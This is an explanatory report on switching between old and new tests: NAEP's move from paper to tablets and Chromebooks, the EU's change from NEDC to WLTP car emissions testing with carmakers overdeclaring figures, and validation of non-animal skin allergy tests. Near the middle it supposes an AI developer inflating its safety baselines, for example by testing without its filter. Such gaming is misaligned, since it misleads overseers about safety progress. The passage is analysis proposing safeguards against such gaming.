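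The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils in reading, mathematics and other subjects. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, runs the tests and reports average scores for the country, the states and some large cities, but not for individual pupils or schools. States have their own tests, so NAEP gives officials a common measure for comparing states.

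NAEP is valuable largely for its trend in scores, which began in the early 1990s and which federal law requires NCES to report. Officials look for small changes. On a scale of 0 to 500, eighth-grade mathematics scores peaked at 285 in 2013, according to K-12 Dive, and were 283 in 2017. If tablets alone had lowered scores by a few points, that drop would have hidden any real change of this size.

### Random assignment within schools

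In 2015, NCES tested a small group of pupils on tablets and most pupils on paper, then reversed the proportions in 2017 (National Assessment Governing Board, *Governing Board Cites Expert Analysis in Confirming NAEP's Ongoing Trend*, 2018). In each subject and grade, roughly 150,000 pupils took the 2017 test on a tablet and 40,000 took it on paper. Carr (2018), writing as associate commissioner of NCES, put the usual numbers in a state at about 2,200 on tablets and 500 on paper.

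Pupils within each school were randomly assigned to paper or tablets, so differences between schools could not distort the comparison. NCES's *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment* mentions one exception, which is that everyone took the same version in schools with fewer than 21 pupils. No pupil took both versions. Carr reported that the two groups were nearly identical in their main demographic characteristics. Random assignment is a stronger reason to think the groups were comparable, because it also tends to balance characteristics that nobody recorded.

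Six of the ten blocks of questions in the tablet mathematics test were adapted from the 2015 paper test, and the other four were new. NCES brought its own tablets and local network so that a school's slow equipment couldn't affect scores. Pupils worked through a short tutorial before the test.

### From old paper scores to new tablet scores

NCES linked the tablet scores to earlier years using two of the designs described above. It first linked the 2015 and 2017 paper results through the questions they shared, then linked the 2017 paper results to the tablet results through the equivalent groups.

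Linking the tests through shared questions would have given the wrong answer in the second step. Suppose one group of pupils gets 60% of a set of reading questions right on paper, and another group gets 55% of the same questions right on a tablet. A link through shared questions assumes that the questions are equally hard in both forms, so the lower score would mean that the tablet group reads less well, whereas a link through equivalent groups assumes that the pupils are equally able, so the lower score would mean that the tablet test is harder. Random assignment makes the second assumption much safer.

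NCES's *2019 NAEP Transition to DBA and Mode Evaluation* gives the same reasoning for the twelfth-grade tests, which moved to tablets two years later. NCES converted the tablet scores for those tests by linear linking.

The conversion adds an error of its own. NCES's *NAEP Variance Estimation During Transition to Digitally Based Assessment* includes it whenever a comparison runs from a tablet year back to a paper year:

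variance of the change = variance of the paper result + variance of the tablet result + variance of the link

For example, if the standard errors are 0.3 points for the paper result, 0.2 for the tablet result and 0.4 for the link, the change has a standard error of √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16), or 0.54 points. Without the link's error, it would be 0.36. The link's error affects every later comparison with a paper year, so the size of the 2017 paper sample limits how precisely tablet scores can be compared with those from the 1990s.

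### How much harder the tablet test was

Pupils did worse on tablets in both subjects and both grades. Carr gave these differences in the average percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Subject | Grade 4, paper minus tablet | Grade 8, paper minus tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Reading | 5.3 points | 1.9 points |

Testers call such a difference a mode effect. These figures compare two whole tests, so the new questions may account for part of the gap. The 2019 study of twelfth-graders avoided this problem by comparing only questions that appeared on both paper and tablet. Tablets still lowered the average by 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in reading. *Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, a later analysis of about 930,000 pupils, also found lower scores on digital tests in most subjects and grades, with the largest effect in fourth-grade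 reading.

NCES then had to check whether one national conversion worked for every group of pupils. The conversion had made the national paper and tablet averages match, so NCES compared converted tablet scores with paper scores within groups of pupils nationwide. Most of the differences by sex and race were under a point. The largest was in fourth-grade reading, where Asian and Pacific Islander pupils scored 2.7 points higher on tablets, but this was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in mathematics, for fourth-graders with disabilities. The later analysis also found small and mostly non-significant differences between groups.

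### Louisiana's objection

NAEP results normally come out in October, but NCES spent about six more months comparing the paper and tablet versions and published the results on April 10, 2018. States saw their own results earlier, on condition that they keep them confidential. On March 23, Louisiana's superintendent of education questioned whether the national conversion was fair to every state in *Letter to Dr. Peggy Carr* (White, 2018).

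Suppose tablets lower scores by 5 points nationally but by 8 points in one state. The national conversion adds back only 5, so the state's reported score is 3 points too low. White thought this could have happened in Louisiana, where no fourth- or eighth-grader had ever been required to take a state test on a computer.

Carr replied on April 9 with Louisiana's results on both versions. The table combines them with the changes since 2015 reported in Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year’s NAEP results?* (2018). Most of the changes are approximate.

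| Louisiana test | Reported change, tablets | Change on paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | −4.6 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | −5 | −5.5 | +0.5 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | −2 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Grade 8 reading | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The switch to tablets might explain most of the fall in fourth-grade reading but none of the fall in fourth-grade mathematics. None of the four differences was statistically significant. They also went in both directions, though poor computer skills should have lowered the tablet scores on all four tests.

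Still, the lack of significance is weak reassurance because only about 500 pupils in a state took the paper test. If a 3-point difference was not significant, its standard error must have been more than about 1.5 points. With an error that large, a real difference had to be at least 4.3 points for NCES to have an 80% chance of detecting it. NCES could easily have missed a 3-point effect, which is enough to turn a fall of 1.6 points into one of 4.6.

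NCES made 208 comparisons nationwide, covering two subjects and two grades in 52 states and other jurisdictions. Of these, 21 were significant, while chance alone would produce about 10. Only two remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Carr concluded that the variation was largely what sampling would produce, but the 21 significant results suggest that tablets did affect states somewhat differently.

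If the errors are roughly normal and similar in size across states, a rough calculation from the 21 significant results suggests that about 30% of the variance in the observed differences was real and the rest was chance. The best guess for Louisiana's extra tablet effect in fourth-grade reading would then be about 0.9 points instead of 3. White's concern was reasonable, but tablets probably explain only a minor part of the reported fall.

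NCES also checked whether the 21 significant differences changed what it would report about a state's progress. In 13 cases they did not. In seven of the other eight, the state's trend looked better on tablets. The check left out Louisiana because the difference between its paper and tablet results was not significant. But the state's fourth-grade reading result changed from a non-significant fall on paper to a significant one on tablets.

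### The evidence from Johns Hopkins

White had shared data with Bjorklund-Young and Steiner, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Their paper, *The 2017 NAEP Results*, reported that a number of other states also had a fall that was significant on tablets but not on paper. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a state's paper result comes from less than a quarter as many pupils as its tablet result, so a fall of the same size is less likely to be significant on paper.

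The main analysis compared states by their pupils' earlier experience with online tests. In 11 states, most elementary pupils had taken only paper state tests in 2016. One of the 11 improved in fourth-grade reading between 2015 and 2017, compared with 48% of the other states. On average, states that had used online tests did about 2 points better in fourth-grade reading and 1.6 points better in fourth-grade mathematics. The pattern was weaker in eighth-grade reading and absent in eighth-grade mathematics. Allowing for poverty, race and class sizes hardly changed the fourth-grade results.

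This is a correlation, as Chalkbeat pointed out, and states with online tests may have been improving faster for other reasons. The 2017 paper scores could have helped settle the question. If tablets caused the gap between the two groups of states, it should disappear when both the 2015 and 2017 scores come from paper, but it should remain if better teaching caused it.

Pooling the states makes this test much more powerful than checking Louisiana alone. If each state's difference between paper and tablet has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between the averages of 11 states and 40 states has a standard error of only about 0.7, so a 2-point effect would be easy to detect. But Bjorklund-Young and Steiner understood that NCES would give each state only its own paper results, labelled as unofficial, so they asked NCES to publish every state's paper results.

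### Arguments for and against unpublished results

NCES had good reasons to wait. If it had published raw tablet scores in October, readers would have mistaken the effect of the tablets for a fall in students' ability, especially in fourth-grade reading. Publishing two unreconciled figures also causes trouble, as the Census Bureau found when it did so for unemployment in 1954.

The comparison failed for a writing test given the same year. NCES's *2017 Writing* reports that eighth-graders using tablets scored lower than students who had used laptops, both in 2011 and in a 2017 comparison group. NCES concluded that it could not tell whether the device or weaker writing was responsible. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that NCES did not release the 2017 writing data. This avoided publicizing a decline that may not have been real, but it also left the public without results from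 a national test.

NCES could have published both sets of scores without revealing the questions. It has reason to keep those secret, because it saves most of them for later tests.

The main danger of withholding results is that whoever sees them first can choose the most convenient analysis. In 2017, NCES could reasonably have used one national conversion, reported paper scores for states where the versions disagreed, or started a new series. It had an interest in continuing the old series, and well before the release Carr told reporters, according to K-12 Dive, that NCES would likely be able to do so for all states and groups. In the letter to White, Carr justified keeping the series by citing the "lack of any overwhelming evidence to the contrary", a standard that favors continuity.

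Nothing suggests that NCES skewed the analysis, and the evidence mostly supports its decision. But outsiders couldn't check the state comparisons on the day of the release. An AI company that runs an unpublished trial would be more tempted to skew the analysis, because the scores are for its own products.

One safeguard is a plan written in advance, and NCES had at least part of one. Its *ED Response to OMB Passback*, a 2016 exchange with the White House budget office, described a study that would measure the effect of tablets and potentially adjust for it. A complete plan would also set a limit on how far a state's results could differ between the paper and tablet versions before NCES treated that state separately. Working out that limit beforehand would have shown that 500 paper tests per state were too few to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

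Outside review also helps, particularly from people with a reason to look for faults. Carr listed four expert panels that NCES had consulted, all attached to NAEP or its Governing Board. White's letter led to detailed state figures within 17 days. White could ask the right questions because states had seen their results before publication.

After its decision, NCES could have published the paper and tablet results for every state together, with one set marked as official. Instead, it gave each state only its own paper results, which made selective publication more likely. Bjorklund-Young and Steiner expected some states to release theirs and others not to. Carr promised a white paper with every state's figures soon after the release, but the published study is dated 2020.

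### The 2024 change of device

In 2024, NCES began replacing its Microsoft Surface Pro tablets with Chromebooks, which have slightly smaller screens and no stylus. It split pupils within schools between the two devices in a ratio of 13 to 12, with the larger group on the old device, and gave both groups the same questions. The *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Science at Grade 8* explains that this allowed the old series of scores to continue even if NCES failed to make scores from the two devices comparable.

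If NCES had abandoned the tablet results in 2017, a typical state would have had 500 pupils instead of 2,700, making the standard error of its average about 2.3 times as large. Abandoning the Chromebook results in 2024 would have made standard errors only 1.4 times as large, because the split was nearly even. A nearly even split also makes it easier to detect a difference between versions. With the same 2,700 pupils, such a split would have cut the standard error of each state's tablet effect in 2017 by about 22%.

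Even with the fallback, the U.S. Department of Education warned that the 2024 mathematics and reading results would be late because NCES needed time to compare the devices.

Donoghue and Xu, in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*, describe the same design for twelfth grade. These are the differences in average score for the three tests, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

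| Test | Surface Pro minus Chromebook | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 science | 0.2 points | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| Grade 12 mathematics | 0.4 points | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| Grade 12 reading | 0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 |

The intervals make a large overall effect unlikely. The studies also compared the devices in 13 overlapping groups of pupils on each test and found no significant difference in any group. The estimates for small groups are much less precise. Twelfth-graders with disabilities scored 3.6 points higher on the Surface Pro in mathematics but 3.6 points lower on it in reading. The opposite signs suggest that these differences are due to chance, but the mathematics interval runs from −0.3 to 7.5 points, so a real disadvantage on Chromebooks is still possible.

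NCES made another change in 2026, when it let schools use their own computers if these met its technical requirements, partly because bringing devices to schools had become expensive. Schools with suitable computers may differ from other schools, so NCES planned to have some of them use NCES devices for comparison (*National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026*, 2025). The reading and mathematics tests also followed new content frameworks that year, so a fair comparison of devices won't by itself show whether the new scores can continue the old series. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment Schedule* (2026) lists the first results for early 2027.

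For the three 2024 tests, NCES decided that the questions worked nearly the same way on both devices. It therefore linked the devices through the shared questions, which it had been unable to do with paper and tablets, and reported the combined results as a continuation of the old series. This leaves any small device effect in the scores. If Chromebooks lowered scores by 1 point, the combined 2024 average would be about half a point too low, and it would falsely drop by another half point once every pupil used one.

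## The change of Europe's car emissions test

Europe's carmakers, unlike the households in the US unemployment survey and the pupils in US schools, stood to gain from how the old and new results compared. When the European Union (EU) began replacing its laboratory test of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in 2017, each manufacturer's future limits depended on its cars' results on both tests, so a manufacturer could loosen its limits by recording higher emissions on the new one. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, found that manufacturers were declaring higher emissions on the new test than they had measured.

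### Why the EU replaced the old test

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, in grams per kilometre. Until 2017, the official figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test that dates from the 1970s. By 2017, cars on the road emitted almost 40% more than their official figures, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Manufacturers had learned to exploit loose test rules, such as those on tyre pressure and the weight of the car. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) cites an estimate that official emissions fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

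The new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers twice the distance at higher speeds and accounts for optional equipment. It became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It narrowed the gap between test and road emissions, but Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that petrol cars registered in 2021 still emitted 23.7% more CO2 on the road than in the test, and diesel cars 18.1% more.

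A more realistic test gives the same car a higher figure. The EU had already set a target of 95 g/km for 2020 on the old scale, and applying that target to WLTP results would have made it much stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. No single conversion factor would have suited every car. The Joint Research Centre (2017) expected WLTP figures to be 1.1 to 1.4 times the old ones, depending on the type of engine and the car's emissions on the old test.

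### Two figures for every car

From 2017 to 2020, each new car's certificate gave both a WLTP figure and an equivalent NEDC figure. Manufacturers tested only the version in each family that needed the most energy and, usually, the one that needed the least, and interpolated between them. To support the NEDC figure, they could also run the old test or use CO2MPAS, a European Commission program that simulates a car's fuel use on the old cycle from WLTP test data.

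One advantage of linking the tests by simulation was that if a manufacturer ran the WLTP test in a way that burned extra fuel, the simulated NEDC figure would rise too, making the 2020 target harder to meet. A manufacturer that ran both tests physically could adjust each one separately. The campaign group Transport & Environment predicted in *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018) that most manufacturers would run both tests physically, because CO2MPAS gave figures 11% higher on average than the old test for 24 versions of five models. That sample is small, and about half of the difference may come from corrections to the NEDC rules. But letting the tested party choose between two conversion methods is risky whichever one gives higher figures.

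The overlap resembled a shadow test in that only the NEDC figures counted towards the manufacturers' targets until the end of 2020. But the WLTP figures were on each car's certificate, and they had a delayed effect on regulation through this formula:

2021 target = 2020 target × (average WLTP figure in 2020 / average NEDC figure in 2020)

The targets were also adjusted for the weight of a manufacturer's cars. Using a separate ratio for each manufacturer was sensible because the ratios differed considerably. Suarez and colleagues list measured figures that give a ratio of about 1.10 for Mercedes-Benz and 1.21 for Ford. A common ratio would have been too lenient for one and too strict for the other. The drawback was that each manufacturer's limit depended on its own results.

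### How a bad first result loosens later limits

Suppose a manufacturer exactly meets its 2020 target of 95 g/km on the old test, and its cars emit 114 g/km on the new one. The table shows what happens if it declares the true WLTP figure or one 5% too high. The last two rows use the cuts the Commission had proposed at the time, 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030.

| | True figure declared | Figure 5% too high |
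|---|---|---|
| NEDC average, 2020 | 95 g/km | 95 g/km |
| WLTP average declared, 2020 | 114 g/km | 119.7 g/km |
| 2021 target | 114 g/km | 119.7 g/km |
| 2025 target | 96.9 g/km | 101.7 g/km |
| 2030 target | 79.8 g/km | 83.8 g/km |

The overstatement does not hurt the manufacturer in 2020, when only the NEDC figure counts. In 2021 it can declare 114 g/km again and be 5.7 g/km below its limit without improving any cars. By 2025 it needs a true cut of only 10.8% instead of 15%. If it also found a way to lower its NEDC figure by 5%, it would beat its 2020 target and raise its 2021 target to 126 g/km.

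The 2025 and 2030 rows assume that other manufacturers do the same, because the EU derives those targets from an average across manufacturers. If a company with 10% of sales acted alone, the 2025 target would rise by only about 0.5 g/km, and its competitors would benefit too. For 2021 to 2024, the company would keep the whole advantage.

Outsiders noticed the problem before there was much data. The European Court of Auditors cites a 2016 report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, which warned that manufacturers might save some of the new test's loopholes as a "buffer" for later. Oeko-Institut, the German research institute that published *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, also published a paper on the issue in October 2017, and concluded that the Commission had "unintentionally created a huge incentive" for high WLTP figures. Working through the formula with an invented manufacturer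 would have revealed the problem.

### What the Commission found in 2018

On July 18, 2018, the EU's industry and climate commissioners wrote to the European Parliament and the Austrian presidency of the EU about preliminary findings from the Joint Research Centre. In 114 sets of test data, the declared WLTP figures were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones. AECC (2018), an association of emissions-control equipment makers, put the largest gap at 13%, while the European Court of Auditors put it at 15%.

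BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that declared figures on the old test were typically about 4% lower than measured ones. The reversal fits the change in incentives, but the rules also changed. Under the WLTP, manufacturers can't declare less than they measured, and they must add 1% if they run the test only once or 0.5% if they run it twice. These required margins explain at most about one percentage point of the 4.5%.

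The Commission also reported some evidence that manufacturers had prepared cars differently for the two tests. According to Transport & Environment, which obtained the documents, some cars started the WLTP test with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. Others ran with the start-stop system off or changed gear at higher engine speeds. The Commission put the effect at about 5%. Unlike overdeclaration, this preparation raises the measured figure itself. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives an example that combines the two. A car that should measure 100 g/km measures 105, and its manufacturer declares about 110. A 15% cut from 110 is only about 6.5% below the true starting point of 100.

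That December, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* (2018), which covers vans, required manufacturers to report the measured WLTP figure for every new vehicle registered in 2020, and the rules for cars include the same requirement. A 2019 law then based the targets from 2025 onwards on measured figures, while the targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared ones.

The new reports gave a far better estimate than the first 114 data sets. Suarez and colleagues found that, for 11.4 million cars registered in 2020, declared emissions averaged 129.3 g/km, 4.8% above the measured average of 123.4 g/km. The measured figures gave a starting point of 110.1 g/km and a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. The target would have been about 98 g/km with declared figures.

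The 2021 baseline will matter for a long time, because the Commission's latest proposal for 2035 still sets the target as a percentage cut from it, according to ICCT (2025), a research group on clean transport.

Keeping declared figures for 2021 to 2024 meant relatively stricter limits for manufacturers that had declared more accurately. The average overdeclaration was below 2% for Hyundai and Kia but above 6% for Seat and Ford's German company, Ford-Werke.

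Using measured figures also doesn't prevent a flat battery in the test car from inflating the result. The Commission wanted manufacturers to set up cars in the same way for both tests, but the published averages can't show how consistently they did so. The measured WLTP average was 1.157 times the NEDC average. If the way cars were prepared had inflated the WLTP measurements by 5%, the true ratio would be 1.10. Both ratios are within the range that the Joint Research Centre had forecast.

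### The manufacturers' explanation

The manufacturers denied any manipulation. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reports that Germany's car industry association said reporting higher emissions would be "counterproductive", and that Volkswagen said independent institutions carried out its tests under neutral supervision. Supervision is a weak answer to the first finding, since a manufacturer could declare a higher figure after a properly supervised test. The European manufacturers' association agreed that nobody should inflate the figures on purpose and broadly supported the Commission's proposals.

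Manufacturers also have an innocent reason to declare a high figure. Cars of the same model vary slightly, and a manufacturer can fail later checks if its production cars emit more than it declared. Suarez and colleagues accept that manufacturers overdeclare to avoid this. But high figures can reduce sales in countries that tax cars by their CO2 emissions.

A fall in overdeclaration after 2020, when high figures stopped helping manufacturers, would suggest that it had been a strategy rather than a safety margin. The fleet-wide data can't show whether this happened, because 2020 was the only year for which manufacturers had to report measured figures for every car. Overdeclaration was no lower that year than in the 2018 sample, which is consistent with either explanation.

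Transport & Environment went further and argued that the manufacturers must have colluded, because any company acting alone would have put its cars at a tax disadvantage. That doesn't follow, because each manufacturer's limits for 2021 to 2024 depended on its own figures, so each had something to gain by acting alone. The large differences between manufacturers don't suggest a common plan either.

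### Baselines that AI developers set for themselves

An AI company that runs its own safety tests can gain in the same way. Suppose it promises to halve its rate of unsafe responses on a new test within a year. Its current model has a rate of 4% with the safety filter that customers get, but the company runs the baseline test without the filter and records 6%, so its goal becomes 3%. If the next model scores 3% with the filter on, the company can report that it halved the rate, although the rate with the filter fell by only a quarter.

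Converting a threshold from an old test creates the same opportunity. In the earlier example with five anchor models, running the new test in a way that reduced every model's score by 5 points would have lowered the converted release threshold from about 76.5% to 71.5%. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer could similarly make earlier models look more capable, so that later progress looks slower. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to reach if the company's estimate of its fastest past pace is too high.

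Nothing in the published accounts of test changes at OpenAI or Anthropic suggests that either company did this deliberately. But a baseline can be biased unintentionally, as probably happened when OpenAI built harder tests from its existing models' failures.

Keeping the results unpublished doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that runs the test sees its own scores. It may even make the problem worse. Carmakers that declared high figures at least risked higher taxes on their cars, while an unpublished bad score does an AI company no harm. Publishing the baseline scores after the trial would restore some of that deterrent.

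The car case is good evidence for calculating baselines from measured results. For an AI test, this means using complete logs of every run instead of a figure the developer chooses to report. A developer that wants a safety margin can state it separately. The old and new tests also need the same model version, system prompt, filters and tools, because accurate logs of a badly configured run would still give a false baseline.

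Independent runs are the best check on the configuration. The EU planned some from the start: *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) allowed the Commission to raise a manufacturer's average if random tests showed that it had understated its NEDC figures. That check looked for manufacturers making their cars seem too clean on the old test, but they could also gain by making them seem too dirty on the new one. An outside evaluator of AI models should therefore look for errors in both directions and publish enough data for others to check. In 2020, ICCT's *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* criticized public data on cars for still not distinguishing measured figures from declared ones.

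A fixed limit, such as 2% unsafe responses, would remove the incentive because it doesn't depend on the baseline. But it is hard to choose a sensible limit before anyone has seen results from the new test. Evaluators could base it partly on results from other developers' models, especially those that anyone can download and rerun.

The comparison with cars has limits. EU law turned each manufacturer's results into binding targets, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds and can loosen them if they want. AI companies also have stronger reasons to look good immediately, since customers and journalists compare their published scores. Both car tests measure grams of CO2, so multiplying by a ratio is a reasonable way to convert results from one to the other, but two safety tests may measure different kinds of behaviour.

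A baseline is in some ways easier to check for an AI model than for a car. An outside evaluator can rerun thousands of prompts without a laboratory, and every copy of an AI model is the same, while two cars of the same type differ slightly. But a regulator can still buy a 2020 car and test it again, while outsiders can't test an AI model once it is withdrawn, so they need access to it during the overlap between the old and new evaluations.

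## Replacing animal tests for skin allergy

When regulators looked for a replacement for the standard mouse test for skin allergy, they had reliable human results for only a few chemicals. This made the new methods harder to check than a laboratory car test, which engineers can check by measuring emissions on the road. The regulators had plenty of mouse results to compare the new methods with, but the mouse test is sometimes wrong too.

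Toxicologists call a chemical that can cause skin allergy a sensitiser. In the mouse test, the local lymph node assay, they put the chemical on the ears of mice and measure how much immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. If the cells multiply at least three times as much as in mice given only the solvent, the chemical counts as a sensitiser.

The non-animal methods detect earlier signs of the same process. One mixes the chemical with peptides, which are short pieces of protein, and measures how much of the peptide reacts. Two others expose skin cells or immune cells to the chemical and measure whether the cells become activated. Software can also predict the result from the chemical's structure.

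The OECD's *Guideline No. 497*, first published in 2021, sets rules for combining these methods. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of 38 countries that publishes standard test methods for chemicals. The guideline's simplest rule, "two out of three", accepts whichever result at least two of the three laboratory methods produce. The other two rules, ITSv1 and ITSv2, combine the peptide test and the immune-cell test with a software prediction, and differ only in the software. The OECD added more methods in 2025 and 2026, including some that estimate the dose a risk assessment should start from.

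### Blind trials in several laboratories

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34, describes its general procedure for checking a new test. The developer first fixes the protocol, including the cut-off for a positive result. Several laboratories then test the same chemicals from coded samples, so the staff don't know which chemical they are handling. The organisers compare the laboratories' results with each other and with reference data from animals or people.

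The samples are coded because a technician who recognises a well-known allergen might repeat a negative result but accept a positive one. Using several laboratories shows whether the method works outside the developer's own, and some methods fail at this point. Repeated testing also measures how consistent the results are, although consistent results can still be wrong. Suppose three laboratories each test 20 chemicals three times. If one laboratory gets the same result all three times for 18 chemicals, its consistency is 90%. If all three laboratories reach the same overall result for 16 chemicals, the consistency between laboratories is 80%.

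AI evaluators could copy most of this. Separate teams could run a frozen test on the same model without knowing what score to expect. This would have exposed the kind of trial effect that distorted the 1994 unemployment forecast. Graders could also mark responses without knowing which model wrote them, although some responses contain the model's name or have a recognisable style.

Repeated trials also show how much a result can vary by chance. In the peptide test, a chemical is positive if it uses up more than 6.38% of the peptides on average. The OECD's experts used the variation in the validation studies to calculate that results between 4.95% and 8.32% were too close to this cutoff to classify reliably. Under the default version of the two-out-of-three rule, two clear results have to agree, or the outcome is inconclusive, as it was for 34 of 168 chemicals. An AI company could set a similar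 range around a release threshold and require more evidence for any model that scores within it.

The OECD is revising Guidance Document 34. Harrill (2025) writes in *International harmonization of test method validation* that the project began in 2023, that the guidance is 20 years old, and that methods now include combined approaches and several kinds of software. In *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the European toxicology society ESTIV expects clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

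### Why agreement with the old test is a poor standard

Suppose a test is right 85% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. Two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

The test therefore agrees with itself only about 75% of the time. A perfect candidate would agree with it 85% of the time, and every disagreement would be the old test's mistake. If the candidate has accuracy c, the incumbent has accuracy q and their mistakes are independent, then:

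agreement = c × q + (1 − c) × (1 − q)

| Candidate | Accuracy | Agreement with an incumbent that is 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| Better, with independent mistakes | 95% | 81.5% |
| Equally good, with independent mistakes | 85% | 74.5% |
| Copies the incumbent, including its mistakes | 85% | 100% |

A rule that required 90% agreement with the established test would reject the perfect candidate and accept the copy. But disagreement alone doesn't show that a candidate is better, since a coin toss would disagree with the established test half the time.

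According to the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on Guideline on regulatory acceptance of 3R* (2017), the Dutch medicines regulator warned that treating an animal experiment as the gold standard could lead to the rejection of a better method. The agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, replied that a better method's agreement with the old standard would be "necessarily imperfect but accepted as evidence of superiority". A better method would agree imperfectly with the old standard, but imperfect agreement can't be evidence of superiority, because worse methods disagree with the old standard too.

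The 75% figure also depends on the mistakes being random. If a test wrongly flags the same harmless chemicals every time, those mistakes don't reduce the agreement between runs. Agreement therefore sets only an upper limit on accuracy. A test whose runs agree 74.5% of the time can't be more than 85% accurate, but one whose runs agree 100% of the time could have any accuracy.

The mouse test seems to make this second kind of mistake. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) mentions earlier analyses that suggested low reproducibility, but OECD's experts found the mouse classifications "highly reproducible" after excluding poor-quality studies. They called this finding preliminary because few chemicals had several results, and they traced the remaining inconsistency mainly to borderline chemicals. The mouse test looked much worse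 when its results were compared with those in people.

### Building a human yardstick

Researchers have tested chemicals, especially fragrance ingredients, on volunteers' skin since at least the 1950s. The OECD's experts collected 2,277 results from more than 1,700 publications. About 73% of the results they considered reliable enough did not establish even whether a chemical was a sensitiser, because researchers usually tried only one dose, which was often too high or too low.

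The experts therefore wrote rules for interpreting unclear results and weighing conflicting ones. They found usable data for 104 of their 196 reference chemicals and reached a firm conclusion on 66 (55 sensitisers and 11 non-sensitisers). Human classifications were 90–100% reproducible, but only 14 to 34 chemicals had enough repeated results to check this. Leaving out the 38 uncertain chemicals probably made every method look better than it would in ordinary use, which includes borderline chemicals.

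The table compares the methods with these human classifications. The counts are derived from the OECD's published percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on sensitisers and on harmless chemicals.

| Method | Sensitisers detected | Harmless chemicals cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | 44 of 47 | 2 of 9 | 58% |
| Two out of three | 45 of 54 | 9 of 11 | 83% |
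| ITSv1 | 50 of 54 | 6 of 11 | 74% |
| ITSv2 | 50 of 55 | 6 of 11 | 73% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the mouse test's weakness. The test classified 46 of 56 chemicals correctly (82%), almost the same as the two-out-of-three rule's 83%. But 47 of the 56 were sensitisers, so calling every chemical a sensitiser would have been correct one more time than the mouse test.

A drawback of balanced accuracy is that it weights missed sensitisers and false alarms equally. The two-out-of-three rule missed 17% of sensitisers, while the mouse test missed only 6%. If half of all chemicals were sensitisers, the mouse test would still be the better choice for a regulator who considered a missed sensitiser more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. If only a fifth were, that threshold would rise to about 23 times. ITSv1 is easier to defend on safety grounds, since it missed 7% of sensitisers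 and raised far fewer false alarms than the mouse test.

The evidence on harmless chemicals is thin. The mouse test classified 2 out of 9 correctly (95% interval about 3% to 60%), and the two-out-of-three rule 9 out of 11 (about 48% to 98%). The nine chemicals are among the eleven, so McNemar's test is more suitable than comparing the intervals. Its p-value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18, depending on which two chemicals the new rule got wrong. The mouse test probably raises more false alarms, but the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

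### How the yardstick changed the ranking

Here is the balanced accuracy of four methods, judged first by the mouse test and then by the human data:

| Method | Judged by the mouse test | Judged by human data |
|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus, the software in ITSv1 | 81% | 69% |
| ITSv1 | 80% | 74% |
| Two out of three | 79% | 83% |
| Peptide test alone | 78% | 82% |

Anyone who had only the mouse results would have ranked the software first. Its developers had trained it partly on results from mice and guinea pigs, so it probably learned some of the animal tests' mistakes. The peptide test's developers also used mouse results, to set its cut-off, but it scored 13 points higher than the software when both were compared with human results. That gap comes mostly from four harmless chemicals, so it could easily shrink with more data. An AI grader trained on an older grader's verdicts could have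 the same unfair advantage if it is scored on how often it agrees with the older one.

The peptide test alone also did almost as well as the two-out-of-three rule. On these chemicals, adding two cell tests gained only a point.

The OECD's experts investigated in detail why the laboratory methods and the mouse test disagreed about oily chemicals. The share of the mouse test's positives that the laboratory methods detected fell by 17 to 29 percentage points among chemicals that dissolve over 3,000 times better in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. Denmark's experts suggested a possible fault in the new methods, which was that these chemicals didn't dissolve properly in the watery liquids used in the laboratory, so too little of them reached the cells.

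Other evidence suggested that the error lay in the mouse test. Most of the oily chemicals that the cell tests had missed were poisonous to the cells, so the cells must have absorbed them. The peptide test gave the right answer for 20 of 25 chemicals that had only partly dissolved. The experts also found from the human data that most of the mouse test's false alarms were for oily chemicals. Two further analyses gave the same result, one using other experts' judgements of human data and one adding clinical evidence.

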